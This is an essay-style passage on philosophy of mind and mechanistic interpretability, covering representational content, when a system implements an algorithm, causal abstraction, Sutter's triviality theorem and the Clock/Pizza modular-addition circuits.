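If we count the camera and the faces as part of the wiring, we can check the information criterion by causal means alone. The other two criteria still need a task, because a list of causes and effects doesn't determine which outputs are right. The misrepresentation test is also too easy to pass as it stands, because anyone can force any variable to any value. Forcing a value shows an error only if we already have reason to think $B_2$ should have been 1.

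A trained network makes this harder. Geiger and colleagues imagine one that works like the simple program, except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. We could say that part of the network misrepresents that pair, or we could describe the network by a slightly more complicated program, whose variable means "same expression, or this particular pair". The second description is more accurate, and it attributes no error to the network. This is the same problem as with the dogs and foxes. To call the case a mistake, we have to prefer the less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler and predicts more, or because a larger system corrects the network when it gives that answer.

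The content of $B_2$ also depends on what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child does well with shapes and faces, and knows up from down, but fails when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her version of $B_2$ represented sameness only for a limited range of inputs.

### The exclusion argument

Even if $B_2$ does represent something about faces, that may not help explain what the program does. The argument against content runs as follows:

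1. A machine's state affects the next state only through its physical form, such as its voltages.
2. If we keep the form and the wiring fixed and change what the state stands for, the next state stays the same.
3. So content makes no further difference to any step.
4. What makes no difference to a system's steps doesn't explain its behaviour.
5. So content explains nothing about its behaviour.

The opening premise resembles Jerry Fodor's 1980 "formality condition", which holds that mental processes operate on representations by virtue of their form and have no access to whether the representations are true or what they refer to. Fodor still thought content was useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* explains that some realists about beliefs and desires, including Fodor, expect cognitive science to vindicate these states as computational relations to mental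 representations.

Stephen Stich drew the opposite lesson in his 1983 book. In his syntactic theory of the mind, psychologists should classify mental states by their formal properties and causal relations, and leave out their contents. He thought that if the formal rules already predict every transition, sorting states by content adds nothing and may group together states that behave differently. Noam Chomsky took a similar view of vision science in 1995, holding that there is no meaningful question about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly, and that talk of content belongs to the informal presentation of a theory. Egan objects that if "representation" just means a state between input and output, far too many things will count as representations.

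The argument may also rule out good explanations. Once we have fixed every voltage in a computer, the value of the program's variable x makes no further difference to the next step either, yet x = 20 is a good explanation of y = 25. Stich could answer that the value of x consists in the voltages, whereas x's content depends partly on things outside the machine. Because of this difference, content needs a separate defence.

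Two cases can test the replies. In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools, and when the strip falls below 20°C it closes a switch that starts the boiler. If a lamp beside the thermostat keeps the strip at 24°C while the room cools to 15°C, the boiler stays off. In the second case, the bank starts using its loan assessor in a town with an army base. The program gives a RISK of 0.8 to people who have moved house many times, because 80 out of 100 such people in its training records had defaulted. Soldiers move because the army posts them elsewhere, and only 10 in 100 of them default. In both cases the wiring hasn't changed, and each step happens exactly as before.

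### Content as an explanation of success and failure

Shea can accept that content makes no difference to single transitions, because he thinks it explains why a system succeeds or fails at its task. The wiring explains why the boiler started whenever the strip bent. To explain why the room stayed warm, we also have to mention that the strip's bend correlated with the room's temperature. After someone moves the lamp, the strip misrepresents the room as warm, which explains why the room gets cold. Likewise, the program misrepresents the soldiers as likely to default, which explains why the bank turns away good customers.

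So the argument goes wrong at the fourth step if "behaviour" includes keeping a room warm or lending money profitably. A critic could still say that the broken correlation is the whole explanation, and that "misrepresents" is just a label for it. This is hard to deny for the thermostat, because "the lamp heats the strip but not the room" seems to leave out only that the strip *should* match the room, which we know because people built it for that.

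The loan program shows why this standard can't come from present correlations. In the new town, a RISK of 0.8 goes with a 10% chance of default for soldiers. If that correlation fixed the content, the state would now mean "unlikely to default" and would no longer count as an error. Shea can avoid this result by appealing to the training that stabilised the program's behaviour in the old town. But philosophers who rely on history disagree about such cases. Harding notes that those who share Neander's approach usually deny that a state misrepresents when the mechanism works normally and only the environment is unsuitable. They would have to describe the soldiers' case as a failure without misrepresentation.

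Dretske wanted more for content than this, and hoped to show how it ["gets its hands on the steering wheel"](#). In 1988 he argued that what a state indicates can explain why the system is wired as it is. The thermostat's maker connected the strip to the boiler because the strip indicates temperature, and training gave frequent moves their effect on RISK because they were correlated with default. This explains the wiring well, but it cites what the state indicated in the past. The same explanation applies in the new town, where the state no longer reliably indicates default, so it doesn't show that the state's present relation to the world has any influence on the present step.

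### Changing the content and nothing else

Michael Rescorla argued in 2014 that content can pass the interventionist test for causes, and he rejected the view that computing is purely formal symbol manipulation. Content does pass the test in an easy sense. Changing an applicant's INCOME from 20,000 to 40,000 makes the state represent a larger income, and RISK may fall. Cooling the thermostat's strip along with the room changes what the strip represents and starts the boiler.

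The obvious objection is that the voltages, or the bend in the strip, caused the effect. If someone bends the strip by hand, the boiler starts whatever the temperature is. A state's content can change while its vehicle stays the same, so although the two normally change together, an interventionist could not object on that ground to holding the vehicle fixed. If the bank starts taking applications in another currency, 40,000 stands for a different income and the program gives the same RISK as before, but the change affects whether the bank lends to the right people. So on the demanding version of the test, content makes a difference to effects outside the machine but not to the machine's next step. The move to the army town is a slightly different test because, on Shea's account, it changes whether the content of RISK is true without changing the content itself.

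### Content as a gloss

Egan accepts much of the exclusion argument, but only for cognitive content. On her account, a mechanism computes the same mathematical function wherever it is, so the loan program computes the same one in both towns. General facts about the environment explain why computing that function used to be useful and now isn't. Calling the state a judgement about risk is a gloss that lets people sort the program's runs into accurate and mistaken ones.

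This fits the thermostat very well. The loan program is a harder case for Egan's claim that mathematical descriptions support talk of mistakes. Unlike the drunk person's brain in her example, the program doesn't miscalculate anything, so we can identify its error about the soldiers only by comparing RISK with how often they default.

A commenter on Egan's summary of her book objected that she can't separate the gloss from the theory. The commenter argued that scientists start with abilities they have already described in terms of what the animal is doing, such as catching prey, and that this description determines which correlations they consider relevant. Egan replied that what a theory explains can involve content even if the explanation doesn't. Her reply is right as a matter of logic, since a chemist can explain why a cake tastes good without counting taste as a chemical fact.

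*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* makes a stronger objection, that content depends on how the system itself encodes and decodes information, not on what researchers find useful. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, also disagrees with Egan's treatment of cognitive content as a gloss. How the rest of the loan program responds to a state is a fact about the program, not about anyone's interests. But encoding and decoding seem to suggest different contents for the state. A soldier's number of past addresses produces it, and the program responds by raising RISK. An engineer could say that the state correctly represents how often the soldier has moved, while the bank says that it wrongly represents him as unreliable. The two agree about every causal fact, which gives Egan some support.

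### Ramsey's demand

In his 2007 book, William Ramsey raises the prior question of whether an internal state is a representation at all. He argues that anyone who calls it one has to show that it functions as one, as a map or a sentence does. Responding reliably to some condition and then causing something isn't enough. The firing pin of a gun responds to the trigger and causes the shot, but nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger.

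By this standard the thermostat's strip is just a link in a causal chain, and saying that it misrepresents the temperature when the lamp heats it adds little. The firing pin is also a problem for Harding's criteria. Its movement carries information about the trigger, the gun uses that movement to fire, and if the pin moves because someone dropped the gun, one could call that a misrepresentation. This doesn't refute Harding, who doesn't offer the criteria as sufficient, but meeting all three may not show that a component represents anything in Ramsey's sense. The state in the loan program that responds to frequent moves may, like the firing pin, represent nothing in that sense.

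Ramsey is more willing to accept states that work as models. Suppose a delivery program uses a stored map of a town to plan routes before the van sets out. If the owner moves the program to another town without replacing the map, the van will take wrong turns. Each step still depends only on the stored bits, as Stich would insist. But anyone who compares the map with the streets can predict that the van will go wrong where the two differ along its route. A list of the program's internal steps would predict the same turns without showing which were wrong.

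## When a physical system implements a program

The dispute over Shagrir's gate rests on the assumption that a device fits only a few functions. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a loose enough view of what running a program involves, nearly everything runs every program. For example, Searle said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If that were right, we would learn nothing about a brain or a chip from knowing which program it runs.

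On the loose view, a physical system implements a program as long as some mapping from the system's physical states to the program's states has the system going through the right states in the right order. Suppose a program controls a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock in the sun gets slightly warmer every minute, so in four minutes it passes through four different states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we map $r_1$ and $r_4$ to green, $r_2$ to amber and $r_3$ to red, then on this view the rock has run the program. Under another mapping, the rock has run four steps of a chess program in the same four minutes.

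These mappings cover only what actually happened. Suppose pedestrians can press a button to turn the light red sooner. The program then has a rule for what happens if someone presses the button while the light is green, even if nobody ever does. Nothing about the rock corresponds to this rule. Geiger and colleagues explain that Putnam's and Searle's arguments also treat each state of a program as an undivided whole. David Chalmers (1996) instead described a program's state as a list of components, such as the colour of the light, the button and a timer. To run the program, a system needs a part for each component, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Nobody can point to one part of the rock that works as the button and another that works as the light, where a change in the first would turn the second from green to red.

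This rules out the rock as described, but it doesn't tell us which parts and which mappings are acceptable in general.

### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard make Chalmers's idea more precise with causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this theory as a foundation for simplifying the known but opaque details of AI models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from the values of others. The line y = x + 5 is a causal model with two variables. Running a model means working out all the values in order, starting from the inputs. The simplest way to intervene on a variable is to replace its rule with a fixed value.

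Suppose L is a detailed model of a system, such as a neural network with all its units, and H is a simpler one, such as a program with a few variables. We need a mapping τ from states of L to states of H, and a mapping ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. The two models match if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i that we allow, where $L_i$ is L after the intervention. On the left side, we intervene on the detailed model, run it, and map the result to the program. On the right side, we map the intervention first and then run the program. The condition also covers the case where nobody intervenes, so normal runs have to agree too.

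In a constructive abstraction, each program variable has a set of detailed variables whose values alone determine its value. These sets don't overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to none of them. This corresponds closely to Chalmers's demand for separate parts.

Researchers often test the condition with interchange interventions. They run the system on one input, but set some of its variables to the values they would have for a different input. For example, someone who thinks the loan assessor's state $s_3$ tracks foolhardiness could process Ann's application with $s_3$ set to its value for Bob. If that is right, RISK should take the value it would have for someone with Bob's foolhardiness who was otherwise like Ann.

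L and H are mathematical objects, so anyone who applies the definition to a physical system must first describe that system as a causal model. This is easy for a neural network, since its weights already give a rule for every unit. For a brain, people could dispute the description.

### The matching circuit

The task of checking whether two shapes and two faces match in the same way comes from research on animals and children. It is a version of a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. According to Geiger and colleagues, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and several other species have not. Children as young as two succeed only when given explicit symbols. Some researchers thought that the task required symbolic reasoning and that neural networks could not learn it in a general way.

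As before, $B_1$ and $B_2$ record whether the shapes and the faces match, and the output C is 1 if they are equal. I'll call this program the matching circuit. Geiger and colleagues also give a small neural network, with weights set by hand, that implements it. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output, and every unit replaces a negative total with zero. (Engineers call such units ReLUs.) The first layer computes

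$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

and does the same with $x_3$ and $x_4$ to get $h_3$ and $h_4$. Let p be $h_1 + h_2$, which is the size of the gap between the two shape inputs, and let q be $h_3 + h_4$, the gap between the two face inputs. The second layer computes p, q, max(0, p − q) and max(0, q − p). The output is

$$Y = \max\big(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

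and we read Y = 0 as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no". If every input is 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| Shapes | Faces | p | q | Total before the threshold | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

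All four answers are right. The minus sign in front of 0.99 is essential, because with a plus sign Y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ and the network would wrongly answer "no".

To match the network with the circuit, we assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, which is 1 when they are equal. We assign $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$ in the same way, and Y to C. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. When both pairs match, Y is 0. If we then give $h_3$ and $h_4$ the values they have for an input with different faces, q becomes 1, Y becomes 0.01 and the answer changes to "no". Setting $B_2$ to 0 in the circuit has the same effect. The table covers every interchange intervention on the first layer, since p and q can only be 0 or 1 whichever inputs their values come from.

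### The shortcut circuit

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the task learned to handle new objects, but researchers could not find separate sets of hidden units for $B_1$ and $B_2$. They found the two variables only after rotating a hidden layer's activation space, which describes the layer by new directions rather than by its units.

A rotation is an example of what Geiger and colleagues call a translation, a one-to-one change of variables that loses no information. Suppose one unit holds a price plus an age and another holds the price minus the age. For a price of 20 and an age of 30, the units hold 50 and −10, and the price can be recovered as half their sum. Under the definition Geiger and colleagues propose, a system implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of some allowed translation of the system.

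So whether a system implements a program depends heavily on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second circuit, which we can call the shortcut circuit. Its variable $D_1$ is 1 if the shapes match, but nothing else in the circuit depends on $D_1$. Another variable, $D_2$, gets the final answer directly from the four inputs, which it could do with a sixteen-entry lookup table, and the output C copies $D_2$. The shortcut circuit always gives the same answers as the matching circuit, but no part of it compares the faces.

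We can still translate $D_1$ and $D_2$ into $B_1$ and $B_2$. We set $B_1$ equal to $D_1$, and set $B_2$ to 1 whenever $D_1 = D_2$. For instance, if the shapes match and the answer is "yes", the faces must match too, so $B_2$ gets the right value. We can also recover $D_1$ and $D_2$ from $B_1$ and $B_2$, so the translation loses no information.

The trouble appears when we intervene. Setting $B_1$ to 1 in the matching circuit makes the answer depend only on the faces, but setting $D_1$ to 1 in the shortcut circuit doesn't change the answer. To get the same effect, an experimenter also has to replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that compares the two faces, a comparison the shortcut circuit lacks. Reproducing the effect of setting $B_1$ to 0 requires the opposite rule.

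Geiger and colleagues point out that these operations still behave properly in some respects. For example, someone can intervene on $B_1$ without disturbing $B_2$ and combine the two interventions in either order. They also suggest that the vehicle for "the shapes match" here would have to be an operation on the circuit, not a set of its states. This greatly broadens the idea of a vehicle. $D_1$ carries the information that the shapes match but fails Harding's condition that the system use that information, and an operation that nobody performs doesn't cause anything.

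If we allow translations like this one, a lookup table and a circuit that calculates can count as running the same program, even though the difference between them let an engineer predict how each would go wrong when damaged.

### Sutter's theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem concerns translations that treat each layer of a network separately but can otherwise be as complicated as anyone likes. It makes five assumptions:

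1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to any given output.
4. The network is big enough to have a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
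5. The network solves the task.

Given these, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network if we test only interchange interventions and interventions built from them.

The assumptions are fairly mild. There are infinitely many texts of finite length, but they can be listed in order, and there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly lose no information before training, if we ignore rounding. Some language models can't produce every possible output, which would break the third assumption, but this seems uncommon in practice.

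The argument for the theorem begins with a network's normal runs. No layer loses information, so the activations at any layer determine the input. A single real number can have infinitely many digits, so it can encode any input from an infinite list. A translation can therefore turn a layer's activations into new variables that each encode the whole input. We can work out the input from the variable assigned to $B_1$, and then compute the value that $B_1$ should have.

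An interchange intervention creates a mixture that never occurs in normal runs, such as a variable for $B_1$ that encodes one input while other variables encode another. To continue the run, the translation must turn this mixture back into activations. The definition doesn't restrict which activations we use, and the third assumption guarantees that some will make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer, so we can choose those. The intervention then has the predicted effect because we had already built the algorithm's answers into the translation.

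The theorem is weaker than Putnam's and Searle's claim because the algorithm has to give the same outputs as the network, so nobody can use the theorem to show that the loan assessor plays chess. But it is also stronger, because its mappings meet causal demands that the rock's mappings do not. Geiger and colleagues accept it as a new triviality argument that also affects their own definition and, they think, probably all earlier causal ones.

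### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

A mathematical proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that researchers would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations to make interchange interventions produce the results an algorithm predicts, then measured how often the interventions did so on new examples. They compared leaving the units as they are with using linear translations, such as rotations, and flexible translations that were small neural networks.

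One experiment used a small network that was right more than 99% of the time on the matching task. With linear translations, the network fit the matching circuit much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher might have concluded that the network compares the pairs early on and then combines the results. With flexible translations, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the comparison happens. Flexible translations also achieved over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

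The other main experiment used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a good model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or second name mentioned, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but with flexible translations the algorithm also fitted the smaller ones, and it perfectly fitted untrained models of every size.

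These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model still preserves information about the names, so a translation can learn to extract it and then produce activations that lead to the right answer. In that case, only the translation has learned the algorithm. Linear translations were less prone to this. In the 410-million-parameter model, their scores rose roughly as the model improved and came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. Even so, they sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that a linear translation can also contribute part of the solution.

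Only some of the contrived translations were hard to learn, although Geiger and colleagues emphasise the difficulty. In the matching task, flexible translations failed for an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects and then computes the answer in a single step. They stayed at around 50%, although Sutter and colleagues think a more powerful translation would have done better, since the network seems to keep the information. On the sentence task, a translation trained with one set of names failed on different names. But the near-perfect matches with untrained language models show that a false match can be easy to find.

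A similar problem came up in earlier research on language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that many badly designed probes seemed to find more information in random representations than in trained ones. Researchers responded by accounting for a probe's complexity or by using simpler probes. Interventions were supposed to avoid the problem, but the results for untrained models show that they don't when the translation they rely on is flexible enough.

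### Several circuits for one behaviour

Sutter's theorem depends on extremely complicated translations, but ordinary methods can also give more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards that researchers set for explaining a network's behaviour pick out a single explanation. They studied small networks trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, which are small enough to examine very thoroughly. They found four ways in which explanations fail to be unique:

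- Several circuits, meaning parts of the network, can each reproduce its behaviour.
- One circuit can have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms can match the same network under interventions.
- One algorithm can match different parts of the same network.

This could happen if a network contains two copies of a useful group of units, since either copy may be enough to reproduce the network's outputs. There are also several good ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

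If a network contains two copies of a group of units, a researcher who reports both has described it correctly. An engineer who found only one copy would wrongly expect the network to stop working when she removed that copy, but she could correct this by looking further. It is more worrying if two different algorithms match the same units equally well, because then a researcher can't use her tests to choose between them.

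More recently, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines the conditions under which a network has several equivalent circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) argue that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation, and study how to tell whether two models share one. An engineer may want to know this to judge whether a new model works like an old one, but the answer still depends on which translations we allow. If we allow all of them, Sutter's theorem implies that any two networks that meet the theorem's assumptions for the same task share every interpretation.

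### Which translations to allow

Better interventions of the same kind won't remove the problem. Geiger and colleagues point out that a contrived translation is enough if we want only to control a system and answer questions about what would happen if its variables were different. They even suggest that we could read Sutter's proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms people understand. We need some further requirement to call such a match false.

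#### Only linear translations

The most common requirement in practice is that translations be linear. This excludes the shortcut circuit, because getting $B_2$ from $D_1$ and $D_2$ involves multiplying them, which no linear translation does. It also fits the idea of features as directions. The requirement has some justification, since a later unit in a network begins by adding up weighted activations and can easily use information stored in that form.

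If we allow only linear translations, we might miss variables that a network stores in other ways. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of the activations recorded which symbol it was, while their size recorded its position. As a simplified example, suppose a network stores a symbol with size 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second. A total of 1.1 in the direction for "a" then means that "a" is in both places. To work out which symbol is second, one has to separate the digits, and a linear translation can't do that. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, but this is weaker evidence against such cases if most researchers look only for variables stored linearly.

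Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They lean towards linear translations for the sentence task because the linear scores followed the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. We also can't use a method that assumes linear storage to test whether storage is linear.

#### Natural properties

We could also require the states we group together to have something real in common. A variable that stands for a price before noon and an age afterwards would fail this requirement, and so would most of the translations in Sutter's proof. The requirement also matches what many people feel is wrong with the shortcut circuit.

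However, we then have to say what makes a property natural, and interventions can't settle that. A grouping that seems unnatural to us may be the one a network's later layers respond to. Shagrir's gate has the same problem, since neither way of grouping its voltages is more natural until we know what the lamp does.

#### An independent account of content

Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla would use representational content to narrow the possibilities. On this approach, an intervention counts only if it changes a state that represents something, so a network implements the matching circuit only if it has states that represent whether each pair matches.

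This works only if the content comes from somewhere other than the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain the content of $B_2$ mainly by its causal role in the matching circuit. On that account, a network that implemented every algorithm for a task would have states with the contents that all those algorithms assign. Correlation with the world isn't enough to determine the content. In the shortcut circuit, whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$ correlates perfectly with whether the faces match, although nothing in the circuit compares the faces. An account based on what training or evolution selected might do better, but such accounts often leave the content partly open, as with the frog and the fly.

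#### Predicting behaviour in new cases

Geiger and colleagues prefer a liberal definition of implementation, under which any translation may be enough for a system to implement an algorithm. But they think that saying a system implements an algorithm is a good explanation only if it helps us predict what the system will do in new cases. They say people usually want such predictions because we see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, we often want to know how it will change with further training, and most tasks are open-ended.

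The two circuits would differ most clearly under further training. Suppose someone retrains a system to treat a smile and a frown as the same expression, but uses only examples in which the shapes match. If the system works like the matching circuit and the training changes how it compares faces, the change will carry over to examples in which the shapes differ. If it works like the shortcut circuit with a lookup table, the entries for different shapes may stay unchanged. An explanation that treats the two circuits as the same algorithm would leave out this difference.

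There is some evidence that knowing a model's algorithm helps predict its behavior. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear translations to find causal variables in language models, and found that these variables helped predict how the models would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others should do so whether the prices are in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A test with new names also showed that the translation Sutter and colleagues had trained on the sentence task failed. The model might still have used the algorithm, though, because the test ruled out only that translation.

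This proposal makes the quality of an explanation depend on which new cases we care about. For example, the hand-built network for the matching task implements the matching circuit perfectly for inputs of 0 and 1. If we allow other numbers, its output is above zero exactly when one gap is more than 199 times the other. Given gaps of 0.001 and 1, it outputs "no", although both pairs differ and the right answer is "yes". So for someone who will use only 0 and 1, "it checks whether the two pairs match in the same way" is the better explanation because it is simpler, but someone who will use other numbers needs the description in terms of gaps.

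Geiger and colleagues also say it is hard to see how we could ask for more than an unrestricted translation if we want to explain only one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. This seems too generous, because we might want to know what would happen now if a part broke. If $B_1$ gets stuck at 0, the matching circuit gives the wrong answer whenever the shapes match, whereas the shortcut circuit still gives the right answer every time if $D_1$ gets stuck at 0. The translation can describe the single fault in $D_1$ only as a fault in $B_1$ together with a compensating fault in $B_2$. An engineer would have good reason to prefer a description in which one broken part is one fault, even if she never planned to retrain the circuit or give it new inputs.

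This suggests also requiring that simple changes to the system correspond to simple changes in the program. This requirement works well for circuits, where we know which parts can break separately. Nobody knows this for a trained network. If we treat each unit as a part, we are back to looking for separate sets of units, which failed for the network trained on the matching task.

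## Meaning and wiring in trained neural networks: worked cases

For a few trained networks, researchers have stated both what the internal variables stand for and how they affect one another. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) divide the methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Observing corresponds roughly to Harding's test for information, and intervening to her test for use. Researchers usually need both, and it isn't always clear which of their claims a given result supports.

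### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out its procedure. An attention layer combines information about the two inputs, 512 hidden units process the result, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers.

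The procedure gives each number an angle. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines and combines them using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

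For 10, the cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°.

The score of each candidate answer is the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The right answer scores 1, but 0 and 2 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore does the same calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores. At frequency 5, each hour is 150° instead of 30°:

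| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would do much worse, because an answer one place away from the right one would score over 0.998.

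### How they found the procedure

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. In the finished network, they found several kinds of evidence for the rotation procedure:

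| What they did | What they found | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the network's encoding of the inputs into waves | Six frequencies stood out, and later layers mainly used five of them | The network encodes numbers as positions on circles |
| Compared hidden activity with the cosine and sine of the summed angle | The formulas explained 93% to 98% of the variance in ten directions | Those directions carry information about the sum |
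| Examined the weights from hidden units to answers | The same ten directions accounted for almost all of them | The scores depend on those directions |
| Removed frequencies from the scores | Removing any of the five did harm, while removing everything else cut the error measure by 70% | The network relies on those five frequencies |

They also replaced the activity of 433 hidden units with simple formulas, which did not affect accuracy. When they removed the ten directions from the hidden activity, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

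The description also helped explain how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training and measured how well the network would have done with only its five frequencies. That performance began to improve thousands of passes before the network got better at unseen pairs, so the procedure was forming while the network still did badly on them. But they had taken the frequencies from the finished network, and they say they couldn't have predicted when the improvement on unseen pairs would come.

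This evidence does not settle which number each symbol stands for. The network receives only 113 arbitrary symbols, never numbers. Suppose we decide that the symbol for 1 means 2, the symbol for 2 means 4, and so on, doubling each number modulo 113. Every sum is still right, because if a + b = c then 2a + 2b = 2c. The same weights add correctly under both readings, although the frequency that Nanda and colleagues call 14 becomes 7. Multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 112 also works, which gives 112 readings in all. The wiring therefore shows that the symbols behave like numbers under modular addition, but the researchers knew which number each symbol stood for only because they had chosen the code. As with the machine that doubles strokes, the choice of reading makes no difference to how the network works.

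### Clocks and pizzas

Soon afterwards, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that very similar networks can add in a different way. The paper called the rotation procedure the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the Pizza then takes the point halfway between the two inputs.

On the twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is close to the centre, in the direction of 15°. The point halfway between 0 and 1 is also at 15° but near the edge, and the point halfway between 5 and 8 is on the opposite side, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and all three points lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest the point. It can do this using absolute values, which are easy to compute with units that have a threshold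 at zero, whereas the Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on one input by a quantity that depends on the other.

The Pizza has a weakness. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, whatever their sum is. The procedures therefore predict different scores for an answer c:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$
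$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network whose attention layer they had fixed so that it couldn't vary with the input. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as a sign of being mostly right.

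They also tested networks limited to a single circle. The one with fixed attention got no answers right for certain differences between a and b, as expected if it used the Pizza, while an ordinary transformer's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. When they gradually strengthened attention from one design to the other, they found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock. Many other networks used neither. By their strict standard, only about a third of the single-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and deeper ones did so less often. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular arrangements as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in a network that adds numbers shown as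 images.

### One algorithm or two?

Researchers have since disputed whether the Clock and the Pizza are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the signals entering the hidden units of the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a single frequency in each network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as halfway points would, whereas the Clock would have put them on the edge of a circle. The researchers found much the same in hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

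This is strong evidence that the two networks share a stage, but weaker evidence that they share a whole procedure, because Zhong and colleagues had found differences in how the final scores depend on the inputs. In the network they called a Pizza, making the same small change to either input's position had almost the same effect on the scores. In the one they called a Clock, the two effects were much less alike. As with the lookup table and the adding circuit, such differences could affect which sums fail when something breaks.

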